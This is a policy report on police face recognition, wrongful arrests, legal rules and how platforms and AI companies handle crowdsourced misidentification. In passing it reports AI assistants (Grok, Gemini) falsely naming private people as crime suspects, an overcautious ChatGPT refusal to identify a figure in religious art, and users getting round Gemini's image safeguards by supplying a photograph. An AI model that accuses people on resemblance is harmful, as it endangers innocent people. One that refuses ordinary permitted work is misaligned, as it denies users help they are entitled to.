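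The two cases had also reached different stages. Woodruff's lawyers had gathered their evidence and had to show that it could support a verdict, while Osorio only had to allege acts that would be illegal if they had happened.

In a brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search result is "inherently suggestive". The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues supports this. A court that treats such an identification as fully independent evidence gives it too much weight. Meredith's rule will do little for people in Woodruff's position if judges adopt it but keep accepting these lineups. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

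People who sue a local government, and not just an officer, would also need evidence of more than one mistake. Minnesota Lawyer (2023) describes a man named Perryman who sued Hennepin County after his arrest. The county's training manual prohibited using face recognition to positively identify anyone, and Perryman pointed to an employee who had broken that rule. The court held that one breach did not show a plan to violate the policy, and that "a single isolated incident" did not show a custom. Evidence of other mistakes is hard to find when police do not log searches or tell defendants about them.

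Robert Dillon's suit may test how far responsibility extends beyond the arresting department. According to the ACLU, he is suing the department that arrested him, the sheriff's office that supplied the "93% match" and another sheriff's office that operates the search system.

### Tolbert: a warrant that hid the search

The Ohio case concerns a search of a home, and the man police found there may well be guilty. *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an appeals court opinion, sets out the facts. On February 14, 2024, a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man in a dark Adidas outfit shooting someone twice from behind. He ran toward an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave that area and go to a shop.

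Police sent stills from the shop's video to a fusion center, an office that shares intelligence among police agencies. Its staff used Clearview AI and replied with a "likely match" for Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole. They warned in their report that search results were only investigative leads. Detective Michael Legg then applied for a warrant to search Apartment 1, where he said Tolbert was living on parole. He wrote that police had "received an identification" from the fusion center, and did not mention face recognition. The ACLU says the search had returned at least eight photographs, of more than one person.

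Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit in the apartment. A grand jury indicted Tolbert on 13 counts, including aggravated murder. In January 2025, the trial judge suppressed the evidence, so prosecutors could not use it at trial. He compared the fusion center to an anonymous informant whose reliability the first judge had no chance to assess.

Prosecutors appealed. Law360's *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025) reports that an Ohio appeals court refused in February 2025 to order a trial judge to explain his ruling. The article appears to concern this case. In September, the appeals court reversed the suppression and sent the case back because the trial judge had not made the findings that two legal tests require.

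The first test comes from *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 US Supreme Court decision. A judge asks whether the officer made a false statement in the warrant application, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. If so, the judge removes the statement and asks whether the rest of the application still establishes probable cause. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead or recklessly ignored the risk that it would.

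The second test, from the Ohio supreme court's 2015 decision in *State v. Castagnola*, covers inferences that an officer presents as facts. Calabrese explains that a hidden inference matters more if it bears directly on probable cause and if the reasoning behind it is complex. "The fusion center identified him" leaves out several steps, from the software's ranking to someone's judgment that two faces were alike. If the officer hid such an inference on purpose or with conscious indifference, the court suppresses the evidence even if an honest warrant application would have succeeded. If the officer was negligent, the court adds the missing facts to the application and reconsiders it.

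The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed again. That appeal was pending in April 2026, when the ACLU, two other national groups and the ACLU of Ohio filed their brief.

One of the trial court's reasons looks weak. The court treated the warrant application as a court filing that needs admissible evidence, and the fusion center's disclaimer barred using the results in court filings. But judges routinely issue warrants on hearsay, and a disclaimer cannot change the law of evidence. The ACLU says its argument does not depend on this point.

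The ACLU's brief goes too far, however, in claiming that the application contained no independent confirmation, because Tolbert's address may have been strong confirmation. If, for illustration, the search returned eight innocent people who lived anywhere in a county of 1.2 million, and the building had 20 residents, the chance that one of the eight lived there would be about 8 × 20 ÷ 1,200,000, or one in 7,500. This reasoning fails if whoever chose Tolbert already knew which building the police were watching. His lawyers also say that a state database did not list the apartment as his parole address, and that cameras showed the man entering and leaving a different building, number 363, on the night of the killing.

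An application that disclosed all this might still have succeeded. Legg had learned that the building's front door, which the man had used, opened directly into Apartment 1, but he left this out too. By hiding the face search, he may have needlessly deprived prosecutors of the evidence in a murder case.

Courts can also exclude the search result itself. In 2024, a Minnesota judge barred prosecutors from presenting a face recognition match in the burglary case against Gerald Archambault. The judge found that the program, and the way an analyst had used it, did not reliably produce accurate results. The prosecution continued because an independent tip had also named Archambault. According to the order, which is attached to the ACLU brief, the analyst had not kept the search results, so nobody could check the other 19 photographs on the list.

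### Indiana's lineup law and other state rules

Indiana's 2026 law is aimed at the problem in Woodruff's case. It bars police from putting someone in a lineup based only on a face search, so that witnesses are not shown a look-alike when police have no other evidence against that person. The law's value depends on whether courts require useful additional evidence, such as a plate camera's record of the suspect's car near the scene, or accept a matching age and build.

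State laws fall into several other types:

| Rule | Example | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead only | Alabama: a match cannot be the only basis for an arrest | An arrest on the software's result alone | A witness picks the same look-alike |
| Serious crimes only | Maryland: police may search only for listed crimes | Jail over a minor theft or a bad check | Police search for the wrong person in a serious case |
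| Disclosure | Washington State: police must tell defendants before trial | Defendants who never learn of a search | The defendant is already in jail |
| Court approval | Massachusetts: police usually need a court order to search | Searches with no real connection to a case | The judge approves the search before anyone sees whom it returns |
| Ban | Vermont: police may not search, with narrow exceptions | Any mistake that starts with a police search | Another agency runs the search |

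A serious-crimes rule might have spared Robert Williams and Osorio, but it would not have helped Woodruff, since almost any list of serious crimes would include armed carjacking. The Massachusetts order is also easier to get than an ordinary warrant, because police need only show reasonable grounds to believe the search would be relevant to an investigation. New Jersey legislators are considering limits on the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports.

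Nobody appears to have published counts of wrongful arrests before and after any of these laws, so the case for each law depends on whether it would have prevented the known mistakes.

Kentucky chose to have police departments adopt policies on face recognition. According to the statute on FindLaw, a working group had to publish a model policy by January 1, 2024, and the policy had to specify how search results relate to probable cause. Police in Florence arrested Osorio later in 2024.

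The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy limits police to software that NIST has evaluated and requires records of every search. It also calls for a minimum accuracy in all demographic groups but leaves the percentage blank. A limit on the false match rate for the worst-affected group, at the threshold and gallery size the department uses, would be a much more useful requirement.

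A template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) has another weak clause, under which a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. The clause seems intended to stop an injured person from relying on the policy in a civil suit.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates "post-remote biometric identification", which includes searching for a face in footage after a crime. Article 26 prohibits police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Police must record each use in the case file and report annually to regulators.

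The same article requires police to get authorization from a court or another independent authority within 48 hours when they use such a system to look for a particular suspect. It exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. Most of the searches that led to the American wrongful arrests were meant to identify an unknown person, so the authorization requirement might not have applied to them. The word "solely" also leaves the gap seen in Woodruff's case, because a detective could add a lineup and no longer be relying solely on the system's match.

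Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This would address reliance on a single reviewer, but national or EU law can exempt police if legislators consider it disproportionate.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, at the latest. The date may have changed, so a lawyer or police force relying on these duties would need to check the current text. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has also banned building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

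When the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025, police in England and Wales were using face recognition under their general common-law powers and data protection, equality and human rights law. Without a dedicated law, police leaders were free to abandon their stricter search threshold in 2024 after a month. Such a law could have required them to publish the evidence for the change first.

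British rules on witnesses are more specific. Under Code D of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, police arrange a formal identification procedure for a known suspect, someone they have reasonable grounds to suspect. A video lineup must include at least eight fillers, people other than the suspect, compared with the usual five in the United States. But more fillers help little if only the suspect has the culprit's features. The question of whether a face search result alone can provide reasonable grounds is as important in Britain as the question of probable cause is in the United States.

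### The Detroit settlement, term by term

Robert Williams's suit ended in June 2024 with a settlement that paid him and changed what Detroit police may do. Its main terms are:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. This covers Osorio's situation and Woodruff's.
- Police may not hold a lineup based on a face search lead unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. In Williams's case, detectives had no such evidence when they showed his picture to the contractor.
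- Police must tell the court about weaknesses in the search, such as a poor image. The detective who sought the warrant for Williams had left out such facts.
- Officers must have training in the technology's risks, including higher error rates for people of color.
- The department must review its cases from 2017 to 2023 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and notify prosecutors if it finds an arrest without independent evidence. This could uncover mistakes that defendants never knew to report.
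- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so Williams's lawyers can go back to a judge if police break it.

If detectives had followed these rules in 2023, they would have needed independent evidence against Woodruff before showing her picture to the victim. They had none, so she probably would not have been in the lineup.

All three of Detroit's publicly known wrongful arrests after face searches happened before the settlement. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the settlement works, because newer mistakes may not have come to light and the city runs fewer searches. The police department's review of old cases could provide much more information if the department publishes how many arrests it examined and how many lacked independent evidence.

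### When a "lead only" policy fails

According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. Jacksonville Beach and Hennepin County had similar rules. In Robert Williams's and Tolbert's cases, the warning that a match was only a lead appeared on the search report itself.

In each case, a written warning failed, or allegedly failed, to stop someone from treating a lead as an identification. These cases cannot show how often such policies fail, because an officer who obeys one and drops a bad lead doesn't end up in court. But they suggest that a warning alone is easy to ignore, because nobody has to prove that other evidence exists before the investigation proceeds. Detroit's lineup rule is easier to enforce because a supervisor can ask to see that evidence.

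### Whether police should search for faces at all

People who want a ban argue that police have had years to follow their own warnings, that the failures harm innocent people, and that many victims cannot find out what happened. A ban also avoids arguments about what counts as corroboration. News From The States reports that Dillon's lawyers count at least 20 US jurisdictions with bans, including Minneapolis, San Francisco and Vermont.

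A ban on police use of face recognition can move the searches elsewhere. The Marshall Project (2025), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, got around restrictions by asking neighboring or partner agencies to run searches for them. A ban that also covered these requests would close this loophole, at least formally, but police would also lose some correct leads. Luckett (2025), in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, notes that US government grants funded face recognition as early as 1998, in part to find missing and exploited children.

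A second group would allow searches under limits that courts or outside auditors can enforce. They can point out that checking the person's location or physical description would have taken little effort and prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. Tolbert's case also supports them, since a face search gave detectives a name to compare with an address they were already watching. But enforcement depends on disclosure, and Tolbert could challenge the warrant only because prosecutors eventually told him about the search.

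Many police leaders prefer to rely on training and internal policy, which they can adapt as the software improves. They blame the known wrongful arrests on careless individuals. Training probably helps some reviewers, but the repeated breaches of written policy are the best evidence against relying on training and policy alone.

Choosing between a ban on face searches and enforceable limits requires two figures that police do not publish: the rate of wrongful arrests after face searches, and the number of serious crimes that police solved through a face search and could not have solved with tips, phone records or more detective work. A ban would do little harm if the second figure is small. If it is large, and wrongful arrests become very rare once police must have independent evidence, a ban would leave serious crimes unsolved while adding little protection. Cities could learn a lot by publishing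 both figures before and after they change their rules.

### Generated images, AI assistants and other gaps

Most of these rules apply once someone runs a face search, so they don't address how the probe image was made. A detective could use an AI tool to fill in the hidden part of a masked face, search with the invented portrait, and truthfully report the result as a lead. The rules also don't cover a police department that publishes an AI-generated face, as Goodyear did, and receives an innocent person's name from the public.

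A detective who asks an AI assistant to name the person in a still image may not think of the request as a face search. Even if the law treats it as one, police will have only the assistant's answer to disclose, with no candidate list or score. Rules on AI-written police reports offer a partial model for disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose that AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft.

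Judges have begun to respond when police disclose that they used AI to write a report. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who found no probable cause in a drunk-driving case after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the report. A judge needs to know which facts the officer witnessed and which the tool may have added. Rejecting every AI-assisted report would go too far, because a tool that only corrects grammar does not weaken an officer's observations.

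Private searches can also fall outside face recognition rules, as with the search that gave a bank investigator Kimberlee Williams's name. The Marshall Project reports that police can avoid the rules by using other kinds of AI analysis. Software that tracks a person's clothing or build from camera to camera can also identify the wrong person.

Even officials may not know which agency is running a search. Cleveland's public safety director told the city council in November 2025 that its Real Time Crime Center was not using AI, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026). That may have been true of the center itself, but court filings showed that a city detective had sent a picture to the fusion center for a search.

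### Clauses for a sound policy, and how to test them

An auditor should come from outside the police department and choose cases at random from all arrests, because reviewing only complaints would miss people who never learned of a face recognition search. The tests below are based on failures in the known cases, and no police department appears to have tried all of them.

| Clause | How an auditor would test it |
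|---|---|
| The policy covers every search for a name, including those by other agencies, private contacts and AI assistants. | Compare the department's log with the records of software vendors and fusion centers. Search detectives' email for stills sent elsewhere. |
| Police search only with real images and record every edit. | Trace a sample of probe images back to the original footage and look for features that the camera did not record. |
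| Analysts keep the full result of every search, including searches that returned nobody. | Ask another analyst to repeat some searches with the saved settings and compare the lists. |
| Two examiners review candidates independently and may answer "none". | Add test cases with known answers to their normal work, half of them without the right person. |
| Nobody enters a lineup without written evidence that does not depend on resemblance. | Check that the evidence was in the file before the lineup. Cross out the search, the review and any matching description, and see what remains. |
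| Detectives look for facts that could clear the person before they request a warrant. | Have an investigator who does not know the outcome spend an hour looking for an alibi or a physical difference that the file missed. |
| A warrant application discloses the search and every important fact against the match. | Add the omitted facts to the application and ask an experienced prosecutor from another county whether it still shows probable cause. |
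| Defendants learn about the search early enough to challenge it, before any plea. | Ask defense lawyers in the sampled cases when they learned of it and what they received. |
| Officers save the question and the full answer when they use an AI assistant, and verify its claims. | Choose factual statements from AI-written summaries and look for each one in the original evidence. |
| Breaking the policy has consequences, and the department publishes its mistakes. | Follow each known breach to see who investigated it, what happened to the officer and whether anyone told the person affected. |

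Some tests need only a few cases. If an auditor examines 20 lineups and finds that police had no independent evidence before holding five of them, the department has a serious problem, whatever its exact failure rate.

An auditor would have to check far more arrests to show that wrongful arrests are rare. If an auditor checks n arrests and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, by the same rule that applied to the British software test. Detroit made 115 search requests in 2020. Even if every request had led to a sound arrest, the true error rate could have been as high as about 2.6%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 arrests without a mistake. Few departments make that many arrests after face searches, so a state would have to pool their records, and every department would have to count wrongful arrests in the same way.

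## What online platforms and AI companies can do

Police rules do not apply to a member of the public who asks a chatbot to unmask a face and then posts the result. The company that runs the chatbot can refuse the request. A platform can remove the post, stop recommending it or attach a correction. Acting early protects more people, but in the first hour the platform's staff probably will not know whether a name attached to the image is false.

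### What the AI companies' rules cover

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). xAI now publishes its rules for Grok under the name SpaceXSI.

| Company | Naming a person from a photo | Editing a picture of a real person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No explicit ban. Users may not build face databases without consent or run real-time biometric identification in public spaces. | Users may not use someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity. |
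| Google | No explicit ban. Users may not use biometrics without legally required consent, or track people without consent. | Users may not impersonate someone, or pass off AI content as made only by a human, in order to deceive. |
| Anthropic | Users may not use Claude for facial recognition, and Claude refuses to name people in images. | Claude cannot create or edit images. |
| SpaceXSI | No explicit ban. Users may not dox or stalk anyone. | Users may not sexualize, deceptively impersonate or defame a person, or portray them in a false light. |

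Only Anthropic clearly rules out naming a stranger in an ordinary photograph, in its developer guide *Vision*. OpenAI's rules on building face databases and identifying people in public in real time do not clearly cover someone who asks ChatGPT about a single still. Whether Google's rule applies depends on what local law requires, and whether SpaceXSI's ban on doxing applies depends on what the user does with the name afterward.

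OpenAI once had a much simpler rule that covered unmasking. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), it told users not to edit pictures of any real person without their explicit consent, which no masked suspect will have given. Its current policy depends on whether the result could confuse people about what is authentic. An AI-generated unmasked face probably could, since viewers may take it for the suspect's real face. SpaceXSI's "false light" rule is harder to apply in advance, because nobody knows whom an invented face will resemble until that person is misidentified and threatened.

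OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict police use of their products. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required law enforcement to get its review and approval for any use. Goodyear would now seem to need that approval for its ChatGPT sketches, as would a detective who pastes a still into the chatbot. Anthropic bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate or arrest, although it may agree to different terms with government customers.

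### Whether the tools follow the rules

No one appears to have published a test of whether all four companies' assistants will name ordinary people in crime footage, so the evidence comes from similar requests. When OpenAI released GPT-4V, an early model that accepted images, it reported that it had trained the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people. That figure comes from an internal test, and the model is now old.

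*Contrastive Privacy* (2026) describes a less cautious response from a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers obscured a photograph that included the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and asked the model to identify the people in it. It named the British politician Nigel Farage and the American commentator Tucker Carlson, and gave different guesses when the researchers repeated the question. Someone who already has a suspect in mind could keep asking until the model gives that name, as with repeated attempts at unmasking.

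Safeguards on image tools also have gaps. A reporter for Digital Camera World found that Gemini refused a written request for a picture of a recognizable politician, but a user could get around some of its protections by supplying a photograph. This matters for unmasking, which always starts from a photograph. NewsGuard gave Google's Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, and it generated an image for all 30 on the first attempt.

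OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests using prompts designed to produce images that break the company's rules. The two new models showed a forbidden image for 1.09% and 1.41% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a mixed category that includes fabricated depictions of real people, the new models' rates were 1.64% and 1.53%. The company did not report unmasking separately.

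A low failure rate protects less well against a crowd than against one person, because a crowd makes many attempts and can repost the picture from any that succeeds. Suppose a tool wrongly grants 1.64% of requests to unmask a suspect and each attempt is independent. If 100 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0164)^100, or about 81%.

Companies can restrict a tool quickly when they want to. A week after Renee Good's death, xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI was responding to a different scandal, and the rule did not mention masks. The Washington Times (2026) noted that multiple reports suggested the block was not yet working.

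Refusing to identify people by their faces would also not have prevented the worst false answers from assistants. Grok accused Michael Mallinson after users asked about a written rumor, and it named Christi Hill under a photograph that did show her. A more useful safeguard would be to stop assistants from naming a private person as a suspect unless they can link to an official statement or a court record. Until then, they should answer that police have not named anyone. The closest written commitment is in Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, under which Gemini should avoid "inaccurate news about ongoing violence". Google admits in the same document that Gemini will sometimes break the guidelines.

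AI assistants seem to handle requests for home addresses better. When a writer for EPIC, a US privacy group, asked for someone's home address, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused, at least at first. The writer also mentions a case in which Grok appears to have supplied one.

### Public face-search sites

If a chatbot refuses to identify a person in a photo, the user can turn to a website that searches the internet for a face. PimEyes, one of the best known, has long presented itself as a way for people to find pictures of themselves. It relies on users' honesty to limit searches to their own faces, because an uploaded still does not show whether the person in it is the one searching.

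Face search sites that allow users to search only for their own face could enforce this rule by requiring a live picture from the user's camera and searching only if it matches the uploaded face. This would block most crowdsourced identifications. It would also block legitimate searches by journalists, but they could apply for a separate account. In an emergency, a simpler measure is to block searches for the face in a newly released police picture. This would not stop someone from searching with a version in which AI has removed the person's mask, because its face template may be quite different.

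### Rules against doxxing mostly protect addresses

Once a name is public, platforms rely on their rules against harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Reddit's failure after the 2013 Boston bombing was mostly one of enforcement, because it already had a rule against posting personal information. In its apology that year, the company explained that it had introduced the rule years earlier because attempts to identify someone often ended with a crowd attacking an innocent person, but it had hoped that the search for the bombers would be different.

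X, Meta, TikTok and Reddit all prohibit publishing private contact details and organizing harassment. These rules usually don't cover publishing a name. As of 2024, X listed names, workplaces and accusations among the things it did not treat as private. The first post accusing Mustapha Kharbouch started the harassment without including an address or a threat. By the time users post something the rules clearly forbid, the false name has already spread.

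Platforms could ban posts that accuse a private person of a specific violent crime when the only stated basis is resemblance. Moderators could enforce this rule without deciding who committed the crime, because they would only need to check whether the post offers anything besides similar faces, a similar walk or a deleted web page.

The Brown case allows a rough comparison of moderation on Reddit and X. Volunteers moderated Reddit's Providence forum, and their leader had used the site for about 15 years, according to O'Brien. On X, the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire called Kharbouch "very likely" the shooter, and Laura Loomer kept describing the gunman as a Muslim after authorities had identified Claudio Neves Valente, as Axios reported. X does not appear to have announced any action against the accounts that accused Kharbouch. The comparison favors local moderators who know the history,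 but a city forum has a much smaller audience than X and fewer people competing for attention.

In the Renee Good case, the clearest documented action by a platform was Meta's removal of an account belonging to Steven Grove, the gun-shop owner whom strangers had falsely accused. When a newly accused person's account receives a sudden flood of reports, the platform should suspect a mob and have a human moderator review the account before removing it.

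### How Community Notes selects a correction

X's main tool for correcting posts is Community Notes. Volunteers write a short note under a misleading post, other volunteers rate whether it is helpful, and X shows the note to everyone only if it gets enough support from people who usually disagree. The published algorithm estimates each rating roughly like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

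The program estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without anyone labeling them as left or right. If 100 people who normally rate alike all approve of a note, their shared viewpoint can explain their approval, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises if 50 people from each side approve, because a shared viewpoint cannot explain that. X has used a score of about 0.4 as the usual cutoff for showing a note.

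This design makes it hard for one faction to use notes against its opponents' posts. It works less well in a case like Kharbouch's, where many people believed the accusation for political reasons. If they rate a correct note as unhelpful, X may never show it.

In a 2025 study of X, Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and colleagues compared posts that received a public note with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of the post. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared, because 46% of the remaining quarter is about 12%.

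Platforms have very little time to correct a false identification. In the research cited by Starbird and colleagues, half of all retweets came within an hour. A note that cuts later reposts by 46% would prevent 23% of all reposts if it appeared after half of them had been made, but less than 5% if it appeared after 90%. The false claim that police had named Sunil Tripathi went from one post to thousands of tweets in under 20 minutes, which is probably too fast for volunteers to write a note, rate it and reach agreement across political lines.

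The 46% figure is an average for many kinds of misleading posts, and nobody appears to have calculated it for wrongful identifications alone. Fewer reposts may also do little for the person accused, since a few determined strangers can still make threats. Notes are still worth having because X can show a contributor's note about a picture on other posts with matching copies, which would help with an image such as the police picture of Camden Lee.

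A platform can limit a post's spread before a note appears on it. It can stop recommending posts that connect a private person to the crime, or ask users to confirm before they repost one. These measures are easier to reverse than removal, and people who already follow the account can still see and dispute the claim. They also respond to the problem Axios describes, that platforms reward speed and outrage. Platforms have not published a test of these measures during a manhunt, so how well they would work in one is unknown.

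### Labels and provenance data on AI images

A label on an AI-generated face can warn viewers before any volunteer sees it, but only if the label stays with the picture. Companies use three main kinds:

- **A visible mark** in the corner survives a screenshot, but NewsGuard found that users can easily crop out the one on Nano Banana Pro's images.
- **C2PA metadata** is a signed record, stored with the image file, of how someone made the picture. A screenshot normally loses it, because the phone or computer creates a new file from what is on the screen.
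- **An invisible watermark**, such as Google's SynthID, consists of small changes to the pixels themselves, so it can survive a screenshot. Heavy editing may still damage it.

OpenAI now puts both C2PA data and the SynthID watermark in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. Because SynthID is no longer limited to Google's tools, a check can identify more of the fakes in circulation, provided that the checking tool covers both companies' pictures. A negative result still does not prove that a picture was made without AI.

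NewsGuard removed the visible mark from five images made with Google's tool, and Gemini correctly recognized all five as AI-generated. This is encouraging, but five tests are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Gemini did poorly on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Anthropic tells users not to rely on Claude to detect fake images.

Platforms are better placed than users to check a picture's metadata and watermark. They can do this when someone uploads the picture, then display a label beside it that nobody can crop out. SpaceXSI forbids users to strip provenance data or watermarks, but that rule does not restore data already lost in a screenshot. Checking at upload would also help establish which tool made a picture. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1358*, about altered images of the Alex Pretti shooting in Minneapolis, can name Gemini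 only as the "alleged" system.

"Made with AI" is too vague a label for an image in which AI has removed a suspect's mask, because viewers may assume the tool only cleaned up a real face. "AI invented the lower half of this face" would be clearer. Platforms also have to deal with any name posted with the image, because the label doesn't cover it.

### Where the safeguards conflict

The public had a strong interest in knowing which agent shot Renee Good, because he was a public official who had used deadly force. News organizations used a court filing to identify him as Jonathan Ross. A ban on naming masked officers would have removed those reports as well as the false posts about Steve Grove. Platforms should therefore consider how an officer was identified. They can allow names that come from a court record, an official statement or a news organization's own reporting, and restrict names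 that come from a generated face. Publishing the officer's home address or identifying relatives adds nothing to such reporting, whether or not the name is right.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction by exempting journalism from its surveillance rules, unless someone uses it for a forbidden purpose. Claude still refuses to identify people from their faces, even for reporters. Hill's case shows why some caution is justified even when the subject is an official. The crowd had a legitimate question about police conduct but accused the wrong woman.

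Removing a post can look like a cover-up, as the removal of Kharbouch's university pages did. Rhode Island's attorney general suggested that the pages might have been removed to prevent doxxing, but Axios reports that the frenzy accelerated. A platform can reduce suspicion by leaving a notice where the post was, such as "We removed an accusation against a private person because it relied only on appearance." The notice should not name the person. Some people will still suspect a conspiracy, but that is less harmful than leaving the accusation up.

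Refusals can also hinder people trying to check a claim. In the *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a user describes ChatGPT refusing to identify a figure in a famous religious artwork because it would not name "real people". A reporter may have a better reason to ask, such as checking whether a viral photograph shows the man named in a court filing.

Reporters lose less than it seems when an AI assistant refuses to name a face, because assistants are unreliable at verifying photographs. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in which researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where it came from and when. The chatbots often answered incorrectly. An assistant that refuses to name a face should still help a reporter with other checks, such as finding the earliest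 copy of a picture.

### A plan for the first 24 hours

The plan below is for a violent crime with an unidentified culprit and a picture that is spreading. "Measured" means researchers have tested the step or something very close to it. "Cases" means documented incidents support the step, and "untested" means it is a reasonable proposal without a published trial.

| Time | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
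| First hour | The platform puts one senior employee in charge, agrees on a contact with the police, and links to the official page above related searches. | Cases: Providence police collected their released pictures on one page. |
| First hour | AI companies set assistants to name no private person as a suspect without an official statement or court record. | Cases: false names from Grok and Google. The setting itself is untested. |
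| First hour | Image tools refuse to unmask or sharpen faces from the incident. | Measured: unmasked faces are unreliable for identification. The effect of refusing is untested. |
| First hour | The platform stops recommending posts that accuse a private person on appearance alone, and asks users to confirm before reposting them. | Untested, although measurements of how fast posts spread support acting early. |
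| Hours 1 to 6 | Moderators remove threats, addresses and phone numbers, and save copies for the police. | Cases: Tripathi's family, Kharbouch and Hill. |
| Hours 1 to 6 | The platform labels AI-generated faces and finds copies that have lost their metadata. | Untested for preventing wrongful identification. |
| As soon as police or a reliable outlet refutes a name | The platform attaches the correction to every copy it can find, without waiting for volunteers to agree. | Measured: Community Notes reduce later reposts. The faster method is untested. |
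| Hours 6 to 24 | The platform notifies everyone who shared the false name, and gives the accused person a human contact who can restore a wrongly removed account. | Cases for the contact: Grove lost his account and his appeal. The notices are untested. |
| Hour 24 | The platform reviews each restriction and saves the times at which the accusation, the restriction and the correction appeared. | Untested, but publishing these times would show which steps worked. |

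Restrictions on a name should end when an official statement or a court record identifies that person as the suspect. Otherwise they should expire after 24 hours unless a named employee renews them and records why. If police accuse the wrong person, as the NYPD did with Lee, the platform should attach the department's correction to the original appeal and to copies of it, even if the department has deleted its post.
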